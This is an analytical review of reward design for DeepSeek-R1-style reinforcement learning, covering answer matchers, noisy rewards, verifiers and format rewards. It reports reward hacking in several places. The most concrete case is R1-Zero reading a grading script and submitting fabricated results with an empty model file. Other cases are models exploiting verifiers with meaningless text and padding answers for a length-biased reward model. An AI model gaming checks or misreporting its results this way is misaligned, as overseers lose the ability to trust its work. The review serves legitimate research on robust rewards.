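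Many of the false negatives involved ordinary language. One question asked whether a slow clock or a stopped one shows the right time more often, and a model's answer of "stopped" was marked wrong because the reference was a full sentence. Xu and colleagues also count 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27% as false negatives, but a teacher might mark either wrong, so the false-negative rate depends partly on how much rounding is allowed.

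False negatives interfere with GRPO because when the matcher rejects the only correct answer in a group, every answer gets a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Xu and colleagues found that early in their training runs, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to about 50% of questions, although only about 35% had no correct answer.

The other effect is to penalize correct answers for their notation. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, but the matcher rejects the one written as a decimal. The other seven each get an advantage of about 0.38 and the decimal gets about −2.65, so training steers the model away from decimals. A model can thus learn what a matcher will accept. Gupta and Joshi report models learning to add a box to satisfy Math-Verify, and even to answer in Chinese because a checker rejected English. Some false negatives therefore become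 less common during training. Those that depend on how the reference happens to be worded probably do not, since the model can't predict the wording.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct. They used it to recheck only the answers that Prime Verifier rejected, which added about 6% to the computation. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family by zero RL, one general and one for mathematics, each once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. Adding TinyV raised the average score across four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for the general model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the mathematics model.

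Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues had assembled from questions whose answers Prime Verifier tends to misjudge. The general model rose from 58.6% to 68.7% on it. Its average gain on the other three benchmarks was only about 0.2 points, and it did slightly worse on one of them, a set of competition questions called AMC. The training questions were also known to produce false negatives, so the comparison shows roughly the most that a better matcher could add. A one-in-ten miss rate seems to do little harm on ordinary questions.

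Xu and colleagues also trained the same general model on 5,000 questions with easily checked answers, and it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than either of the other runs. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as the harder training questions, so the comparison is imperfect. But the result is relevant to DeepSeek's choice of questions, because it suggests that a model trained only on questions the accuracy reward can check well may be weaker on the rest.

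### How much error training tolerates

A simple quantity describes the effect of random errors. If the verifier accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of correct ones, then

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

A correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so J is the difference in average reward between them, and GRPO learns from such differences. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that errors mainly slow learning down as long as J is above zero, and that the model learns nothing when J is zero. Its experiments on programming tasks reproduced that boundary. For a matcher that misses one correct answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, J is 0.9. For four-option questions, J is 0.75 if a model that doesn't know the answer guesses. If the paper's argument holds, both of DeepSeek's compromises mainly slow learning and don't prevent it.

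At equal J, false positives do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rate or Fate?*, the final score at J = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors. This favours answer matchers, which err mainly by rejecting correct answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted rewards to test how much error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests that a program passed. With a set probability, they swapped passes and failures in all the test results for a whole group of answers. Up to 20% corruption, the score on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 0.890. At 30% it was 2.0 points below the clean run, and from 40% it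 dropped substantially. The interval for 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, which is wider than the one-point margin, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold.

The arithmetic explains part of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If that happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, which has the same sign as A for any p below one half.

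A matcher that wrongly rejects decimals misjudges individual answers within a group, and it repeats the mistake every time the question comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so they did not test repeated ones, but they did find that errors in individual answers were more harmful than errors across whole groups. At 10% corruption, the best score was 0.864 when they inverted the judgments of single answers and 0.891 when they inverted those of whole groups, compared with 0.900 for the clean runs, though the first figure comes from only two runs. The 20% result therefore does not show that training can tolerate the same error rate from a faulty matcher.

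In mathematics, tolerance for reward errors varies widely between models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH problems when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed with the rewards for 30% of questions flipped.

Wrong reference answers are a separate problem that a better matcher can't fix. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes them from verifier errors, which it calls "often fixable engineering issues". In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiments, researchers replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Guo and colleagues do not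 say how many of R1's references were wrong.

Training on only wrong references lowers scores by about ten points, a surprisingly small drop and a reason to be careful with this whole group of results. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH problems from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Llama models gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so RL's apparent tolerance for bad rewards may be partly peculiar to Qwen.

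## Whether rule-based checks prevent reward hacking

DeepSeek's argument for rule-based rewards assumes that a fixed program is harder to exploit than a neural reward model. One could defend this assumption by claiming either that a rule has no learned weaknesses to exploit or that it measures what its designers want.

A rule-based check such as an answer matcher has no learned weaknesses because, unlike a neural reward model, it does not learn its standards from examples. If the reference answer is 42, neither a confident tone nor a string of random symbols will raise the score. The matcher's mistakes come from its code, so developers can find them by reading and testing the code, and a correction stays in place.

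Whether a rule measures what its designers want depends on the task. A tag checker can't detect whether the text between the tags is reasoning. A program should work on every valid input, but a test suite covers only some of them. If every test of a sorting program uses a list of three numbers, a program that can sort only three numbers will earn the full reward, even though the test suite runs correctly.

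### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Weak tests are common in the collections that developers use for training. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public sets of coding tasks, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. One set was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real GitHub issues, much like DeepSeek's bug-fixing questions.

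Rajan's audit did not show what happens when a model trains on such tasks, so Zhang used GRPO to train a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. In one group of runs, a program earned its reward by passing the problem's original tests, about three per problem. The other group instead used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

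Training with the weak tests rewarded a lot of wrong code. In total, 2,821 programs earned a reward by passing the original tests but failed the larger set, and Zhang's audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. Quirks of the tests account for some of the others. Yet the damage to the model's ability was small. After 400 steps, the models trained on strong tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on problems outside the training set, as graded by the larger test set, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points.

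The incorrect programs that passed the tests did not become more common during training, and the model had written similar ones before training. They looked like real attempts with bugs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to look for gaps in the tests. This is a milder problem than reward hacking, in which undeserved rewards would be expected to increase.

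It is unclear how far this result applies to R1. A follow-up twice as long also found no growth, but R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and is more than 400 times as large as Zhang's model. Recurring errors can also do much more harm than they did here. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives made training stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

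Developers can find many of these weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed only the weak tests. The counts correlated strongly (0.80) with where undeserved rewards later appeared. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an artificial task in which a model applies an access policy and cites its reasons. The policy covers 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which reasons justify each decision. The researchers weakened this check in seven ways, such as looking only at the decision or using a language model as judge. They trained against each weakened version and used the exact check to measure how well the model really did. An audit of the weakened check, together with a short pilot run, predicted what kind of hacking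 would follow.

### R1-Zero on tasks with tools

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about one of DeepSeek's own models. The benchmark gives a model a command line, files and a task with several steps, such as analysing a log or building a data pipeline. The model can solve the task honestly or take shortcuts, and the software records whether it forges an intermediate result, reads material meant for the grader or tampers with the scoring. Of 13 models from four companies, R1-Zero took such shortcuts most often, at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model.

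In one run, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report how well it performed. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script did not open the model file, and submitted invented results with an empty file. The submission passed the automatic check, but a hidden recomputation exposed the fabrication. R1-Zero wrote in its chain of thought that it was prioritizing a valid submission given the limited time. According to Thaman, 72% of the hacking episodes across all models included an explicit rationale.

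Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, for a total of 180 tasks. The two rates are consistent with 25 shortcuts for R1-Zero and one for V3. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the samples are too small to estimate the ratio precisely.

Thaman presents the comparison as evidence that RL is associated with reward hacking, but acknowledges that the two models differ in all their training after the base model. The comparison is also not simply between RL and supervised fine-tuning, because DeepSeek trained V3 with RL too, partly on rule-based rewards. R1-Zero had no training on worked examples or human preferences, which might have taught it that inventing results is unacceptable. Its 13.9% may therefore reflect the effect of rule-based rewards or the lack of this other training. The finished R1, which was trained with rule-based rewards as well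 as worked examples and human preferences, was not among the 13 models.

The benchmark also shows that how often models take shortcuts depends heavily on the environment around a check. When Thaman restricted the models' access to files and closed similar loopholes, the rate of shortcuts fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. This fits the claim that people can repair a rule once they know its flaws, although they first have to think of the flaw or catch a model using it.

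### Judges that have the reference answer

A language model that compares an answer with a stored reference is a middle option between a fixed program and a model of human preferences. It can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, which many matching programs miss. Guo and colleagues consider such judges robust against reward hacking. They say the judges are particularly effective when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, but of limited use for open-ended or long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. They give no measurements to support these claims.

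Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checks misjudge answers. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators, label each one right or wrong. On answers from a strong reasoning model, three widely used matchers almost never accepted a wrong answer. The simplest rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and Hugging Face's library rejected about 7%. On a broader science dataset, all three rejected more than 40% of correct answers.

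The researchers then combined Hugging Face's matcher with a language model that rechecked only the answers the matcher had rejected. They used each combination as the reward in zero RL on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The figures below are percentages from the best checkpoint of each run. For the first two datasets, they are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. For the third, they are results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

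| Check that supplied the reward | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Matcher and a small R1-distilled model | 57.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Matcher and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Matcher and the researchers' own verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The researchers made their own verifier by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. On the difficult cases that the matcher had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. When used to give rewards in training, however, it did worse than the model it came from. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers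 fell steeply. The model being trained had largely stopped solving problems and was submitting single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct. Most of this collapse does not show in the table, which reports the best checkpoint.

This verifier always had the reference answer, but the text it was judging could still influence its verdict. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers are more vulnerable when they write out their reasoning first, since a strange answer can disrupt that reasoning. They tested this with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. In the six kinds they highlight, xVerify, a verifier that gives only a verdict, accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers, while their own verifier accepted up to 35%. When they trained a model against the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, the model's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment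 throughout the run of about 550 steps.

A training run without reward hacking does not prove that the verifier is safe. The small R1-distilled verifier accepted more than 20% of the deceptive answers in four of the six categories, yet the model in training never learned to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would have learned to. Larger verifiers tend to be harder to deceive, but not always. A general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the deceptive answers on average, while a mathematics-specialised model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

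DeepSeek's claim of robustness may still be right for the judge it used, DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than any verifier in these experiments. Nobody has published the same tests on it. But DeepSeek's example prompt has V3 write an analysis before its verdict, the design that Huang and colleagues found easier to exploit. The prompt also has no label for an answer with only minor errors, since "correct" requires no errors and "incorrect" requires major ones.

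The way DeepSeek used the judge probably did more to prevent reward hacking than the judge's design. V3 only helped select fine-tuning data from Dev2's solutions, so Dev2 was not trained for thousands of steps against V3's judgments and could not learn which bad solutions V3 would accept. V3 would have accepted some by chance, but training had not made them more frequent. R1's use of a judge with reference answers is therefore weak evidence that the same judge could safely supply the reward in a long RL run.

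### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a trained judge of proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek returned to neural rewards for mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes proofs, which R1's accuracy reward could not score. They report that models rewarded for final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious logical flaws.

They began by training a verifier. From 17,503 competition problems, they had a model generate candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier had to describe the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the prediction, the verifier earned

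$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its response followed the required format. A fixed rule with a known answer therefore trained the neural judge.

This reward depended on the verifier's predicted score but not on the faults it reported, so the verifier could invent faults in a bad proof and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so they may overstate the improvement.

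The model that writes the proofs has to assess its own work as well. Provided the format is right, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score measures how close the model's self-assessment comes to that score, and R_meta is the rating of the written assessment. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns nothing. If the model admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can earn 0.24. A proof worth 0.5 earns up to 0.62 with an honest assessment and at most 0.50 if the model claims it is complete. Honesty pays, but only as judged by the verifier, so a flaw that the verifier misses still earns a reward.

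Shao and colleagues therefore retrained the verifier as the proofs improved. They had it examine each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no rate of agreement. DeepSeek had named the burden of retraining as a reason to avoid neural reward models in January, ten months before it reported automating much of that work.

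The results suggest that the verifier remained useful. Mathematicians who assessed the final proofs found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These proofs came from a search that started with 64 attempts per problem and checked each attempt 64 times, so they show what the system can do at its best, but not how often the verifier accepted a bad proof during training. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to plot experts' scores beside the verifier's throughout training, much as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

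### Known answers and preferences

DeepSeekMath-V2 makes it hard to defend a simple distinction between rule-based checks and neural reward models. A distinction between questions with a known answer and questions of preference seems more promising, and an experiment at Tencent supports it. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on both kinds of question at once. For mathematics and science questions, a neural verifier compared the model's answer with a reference answer. For about 36,000 general requests, a neural reward model trained on human preferences scored the response from −5 to 5.

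In early runs, answers to general requests kept getting longer without a matching increase in reasoning. The model in training had learned to exploit the reward model's preference for length. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty on long answers, part of which applies once an answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before it. They needed the penalty only for general requests. The two scorers covered different subjects, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's experience with the helpfulness model.

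Many tasks fit neither category. A proof is objectively valid or invalid, but there is no stored answer to compare it with. The same is true of much medical and scientific advice. To score such advice, developers sometimes write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a language model judge which ones a response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured the share of credits gained during training that a panel of other judges rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. A stronger judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

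Neither line explains every case, because reference answers and rules address different problems. A reference answer leaves a judge less room for bias, since deciding whether two expressions are equal takes much less judgment than deciding whether a piece of advice is good. But the text of an answer can still mislead a judge that has a reference, as the collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment showed. Rules are hard to mislead with text, but they can still be poor measures of the goal if they check too little of it.

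On R1's multiple-choice and numerical questions, an answer matcher generally rejects wrong answers and isn't swayed by persuasive text, but it does reward correct guesses and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The programming rewards are harder to assess because DeepSeek has not reported how many wrong programs its tests accept, although persuasive text cannot make a failing program pass.

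## The format reward and whether training needs it

The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it with any reasoning or none. DeepSeek's other reward for R1-Zero, the format reward, is given for writing the chain of thought between two tags, whatever the chain of thought contains. Open replications of R1-Zero disagreed about whether such a reward is useful. One project dropped it and still got high scores. Another found that enforcing a format could wreck training, while a third kept tightening its format rules because its model kept exploiting loopholes in them.

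### The template and DeepSeek's reasons for the tags

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a bare question may lead it to write more questions instead of an answer. DeepSeek therefore placed each question in a template that resembles the start of a transcript. The template describes a user and an assistant who first reasons and then answers. The reasoning goes inside "think" tags and the result inside "answer" tags, and the template shows both pairs in order, with filler text such as "reasoning process here" inside them. After this come the question and a label for the assistant's turn, where the model starts writing. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company limited its instructions to this structure to observe how the reasoning developed without steering its content.

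The template includes both think and answer tags, but DeepSeek's description of the format reward mentions only the think tags. A response with tagged reasoning and an untagged answer may have earned the full format reward. DeepSeek says it used the tags because they mark off the model's thought process, which makes it easier to interpret and to analyse later.

The tags also let software separate the reasoning from the final summary, which two rewards in R1's later training required. The helpfulness model scored only the summary, and the language-consistency reward counted only words in the chain of thought. DeepSeek does not give this as a reason for using the tags.

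None of these reasons is about accuracy, so a model that scores well without a format reward is evidence against DeepSeek's choice only if it also produces the tags. DeepSeek's account of its reward design doesn't include a run without the format reward, so the evidence on the reward's effects comes from other groups, who worked with much smaller models.

### How a program scores the format

The format check can be very simple. TRL, an open-source training library, has a function that returns 1.0 if a response encloses its reasoning in think tags and 0.0 if it does not. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, part of the library's documentation, gives two example responses that are identical except that the second lacks the closing tag and so scores 0.0 instead of 1.0. Neither uses answer tags. A separate function scores accuracy, and its example responses contain a boxed fraction and no tags,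 so a response can earn the accuracy reward without earning the format reward.

An all-or-nothing check gives no credit for a partly correct format. If every response in a group fails, they all earn zero for format, and the format reward has no effect on training for that question. Developers can instead give partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for each of the four tags in DeepSeek's template. A response that lacks only the last tag then earns 0.75 and ranks above one with no tags. But tags in the wrong order, or with nothing between them, also earn credit unless the program checks for those faults.

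When format and accuracy rewards are combined, training can reinforce a correctly tagged wrong answer as strongly as an untagged correct one. Suppose that DeepSeek's two equally weighted rewards are each either 0 or 1, and that a model early in training writes eight answers to a question. One is correct but untagged, one is tagged but wrong, and the other six are wrong and untagged. The first two earn 1 point each and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first two answers each have an advantage of 1.73, while the others have −0.58.

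The tie is less harmful than this suggests because the model can learn both to answer correctly and to use the tags. An answer that does both earns 2 points, more than any other answer. Once the model tags every answer, the whole group gets the format point, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean, so only accuracy separates the answers. The tie matters mostly at the start of training, and mostly for models that rarely produce either a correct answer or the tags.

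Giving correctness more weight than format breaks the tie. In their work on general requests at Tencent, Zeng and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics or science question, −1 for a wrong one, and half a point for the right format. With these rewards, the correct untagged answer in the group of eight would have an advantage of about 2.56, the tagged wrong answer 0.28 and the others −0.47. Training would still encourage the tags, but much less strongly than correct answers.

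### Open-Reasoner-Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omitted the format reward. The researchers used PPO to train Qwen2.5 base models, including versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. A response earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The models still learned the format. To the researchers' surprise, the base model was already likely to follow it before training when given their prompt, and the share of well-formatted responses rose quickly early in training.

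After a tenth as many training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME 2024, a standard set of 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond than one DeepSeek had trained by zero RL from the same base model. High scores evidently don't require a separate format reward. The comparison doesn't show that dropping the reward helped, because the two projects differed in other ways, including the RL algorithm.

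The training still depended on the format, because the program read the answer only from between the answer tags. A correct answer anywhere else earned no reward, so the accuracy reward also trained the model to use those tags. The prompt helped by repeating the instruction to use answer tags, and it included a note that a program would extract the final answer from a box. It ended with an opening think tag, so the model started inside the reasoning and only had to close the tag.

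*Open-Reasoner-Zero* is good evidence that a model can learn a format without a separate reward for it, but its accuracy reward was not independent of the format. The reward as described does not require the closing think tag, so the model probably learned that tag from the pattern in the prompt. With a less explicit prompt, or a matcher that accepts answers anywhere in the response, the model might have adopted the format more slowly or not at all.

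Hu and colleagues go too far in calling their minimal reward "not only sufficient but optimal" on the grounds that it leaves no room for reward hacking. They mention preliminary experiments in which more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could lead to hacking, but give no figures from them. Rewarding only the final answer can also reward lucky guesses, although they reduced that risk by excluding multiple-choice questions.

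### SimpleRL-Zoo and penalties for bad format

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested zero RL on ten base models from several families. Each run used about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. In the standard version, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. All ten models improved. The average score across the mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 27.6 to 49.6 for Mistral-Small-24B, and from 40.3 to 55.2 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

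The researchers then compared this reward with a strict version that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not boxing the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the model eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the beginning and remained stable for longer, but its accuracy later fell and its chains of thought became much shorter.

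The group of eight answers shows how such a penalty can harm a weak model. Suppose one answer is correct but unboxed, one is boxed but wrong, and six are wrong and unboxed. If only correctness counts, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. Under the strict rule, the boxed wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and all the others get −1, including the correct one. The boxed wrong answer now has the advantage of 2.65 and the correct answer has −0.38, so training makes the model less likely to repeat the only correct answer.

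With DeepSeek's bonus, the correct answer would still have a positive advantage. Zeng and colleagues similarly attribute Llama's failure to the penalty, which falls on many correct attempts because many base models can't follow a format well at first. Qwen's late decline needs another explanation, because a model that nearly always uses the box rarely incurs the penalty.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* presents this as evidence against rigid format rewards and cites DeepSeek for the practice. However, the experiment tested a requirement to box the final answer, while DeepSeek's format reward was for putting tags around the reasoning. DeepSeek asked for boxed answers in mathematics, but as part of the accuracy check. The experiment also used a penalty instead of a bonus, and the researchers describe the result for only two of the ten models. The result is a reason to be wary of harsh penalties for models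 that can't yet follow the format, but it is weak evidence about the reward DeepSeek used.

Developers can also teach a format before RL begins by fine-tuning the model on examples, as DeepSeek did with R1's cold-start data. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tests this on Mistral-Small-24B, using about 15,000 short worked solutions. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the base model at the start of RL, but ended with lower accuracy and shorter responses. Fine-tuning for 500 steps did more harm than fine-tuning for 100. R1's cold-start examples contained long reasoning instead of short solutions, so they may not have had the same effect. Zeng and colleagues suggest long examples as a possible remedy.

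### Logic-RL and the shortcuts its model found

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept a format reward in *Logic-RL* and made it stricter over time. They trained on fewer than 5,000 computer-generated puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out from the islanders' statements who is a knight and who is a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the answer is easy to check.

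Under the early rules, the model departed from the intended format in many ways. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning and answered directly, or put the reasoning inside the answer tags. It also guessed repeatedly, added irrelevant nonsense, and resumed thinking after giving an answer. It sometimes filled the think tags with the original question or with phrases like "thinking process here", which closely resembles the filler text in the prompt. A program that checks only for tags would accept either as reasoning.

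A model that can't yet solve the puzzles will still earn some rewards by guessing on the small ones. With three islanders there are eight possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in eight. With seven islanders there are 128 possible answers. Long reasoning brings the model no benefit until it starts to produce correct answers.

Xie and colleagues responded by adding rules that each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and a program had to be able to extract the conclusion. They do not explain how a program could check whether reasoning is genuine, so the rules presumably excluded only the kinds of filler they had already seen.

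In the final version, a response gained 1 point for good formatting and lost 1 for bad formatting. The program checked the answer only after validating the format. A correct answer added 2 points, an answer with any mistake subtracted 1.5, and a missing or unreadable answer subtracted 2. A well-formatted response therefore scored 3 points if its answer was correct and −0.5 if it was wrong.

Training under these rules raised the average accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 19% to 89% on puzzles with two to eight islanders. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81% on the same test. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than any in the training data, the trained model's accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores on AIME and AMC problems also rose, by 125% and 38% of their starting values, though relative increases can look large when the starting score is low.

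The result shows that a model can learn well under a strict format reward, but Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a run that lacked one. They call their reward system "nearly unhackable", which means only that they had stopped finding new shortcuts in this one kind of puzzle. They leave open whether a model would reason better without format constraints.

### Why the replications disagree

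These projects had different format requirements and scored failures differently. The table gives the total reward for each combination of correctness and format. For Hu and colleagues, bad format means missing answer tags. The totals for Xie and colleagues depend on the assumption that a badly formatted response counts as having no readable answer.

| Reward scheme | Correct, good format | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format |
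|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, if both rewards are 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues at Tencent | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, strict version | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 |

In the last two schemes, a correct answer in the wrong format earns less than a wrong answer in the right format. *Logic-RL* uses the harsher of the two, yet its model learned, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the milder one. The penalty alone therefore can't explain the collapse.

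Much of the difference probably comes from the starting models. Xie and colleagues began with a model already trained to follow instructions. They recommend ending the prompt with an opening think tag, which they say makes the format much easier for a base model. If a model nearly always gets the format right, a heavy format penalty rarely applies. Llama-3.1-8B had no instruction training, and Zeng and colleagues gave it a simpler prompt because complex prompts had made training unstable for models that follow instructions poorly.

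A model's existing tendencies can also conflict with a particular format. Xie and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, but it kept writing blocks of Python code that broke their format rules, even after they penalised some of that formatting. The ordinary base model and the instruction-trained one had nearly identical training curves, so a lack of instruction training was not a serious handicap within the Qwen family, at least with this prompt.

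The number of responses sampled per question may also have mattered. Hu and colleagues sampled 64, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* sampled 8. If one response in 20 is both correct and well formatted, the chance that a group contains at least one such response is about 96% for a group of 64 and about 34% for a group of 8. A project that samples more responses can use a stricter matcher, because each group is more likely to include a response that earns the reward.

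This account is plausible but untested, since the projects differ in model, prompt, task, algorithm and reward all at once. It suggests that R1-Zero's format reward was fairly safe, because DeepSeek used a bonus and sampled 16 answers per question. It is harder to judge whether R1-Zero needed the reward, because the best evidence that models learn a format without one comes from Qwen2.5 models, which respond to templates very differently from DeepSeek-V3 Base.

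### What the template does to a base model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3 Base. They tried DeepSeek's template, a template designed for Qwen's mathematics models, and no template at all. Another language model judged whether each response answered the question or continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3 Base had the lowest answering rate of the six, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every question.

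The choice of template also had a large effect on Qwen's accuracy. These are average percentages across five mathematics benchmarks, before any RL:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

With DeepSeek's template, the larger model solved almost none of the problems, down from more than a third, although its weights were the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question most closely matches their training data and an unfamiliar template lowers their scores.

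They then trained the smaller model with each of the two templates and with none, using a modified version of GRPO. Given suitable training questions, all the runs reached about 40%. With DeepSeek's template, the score rose by about 32 points. But the untrained model could already score 33.1% without a template, so about 25 of those points came from restoring an ability that the template had suppressed, and only about 7 were new. The researchers conclude that people should be more cautious about claims of huge gains from RL alone.

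The training questions mattered most when the template suited the model badly. With DeepSeek's template, a narrow set of questions led to a lower final score. With Qwen's own template, the best final score came from training on grade-school word problems. These are much easier than the test questions, yet training on them nearly doubled the model's accuracy, so the model is probably learning to use skills it already has.

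### Training on format alone

Rewarding only format is a more direct way to find out what format training teaches. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) included such a run in its study of uninformative rewards. This is a different group from the one behind DeepSeekMath-V2. In the first version of the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 percentage points on the 500 MATH problems when rewarded for format regardless of correctness. That is nearly half of its gain from rewards for correct answers, but less than its gain from random rewards.

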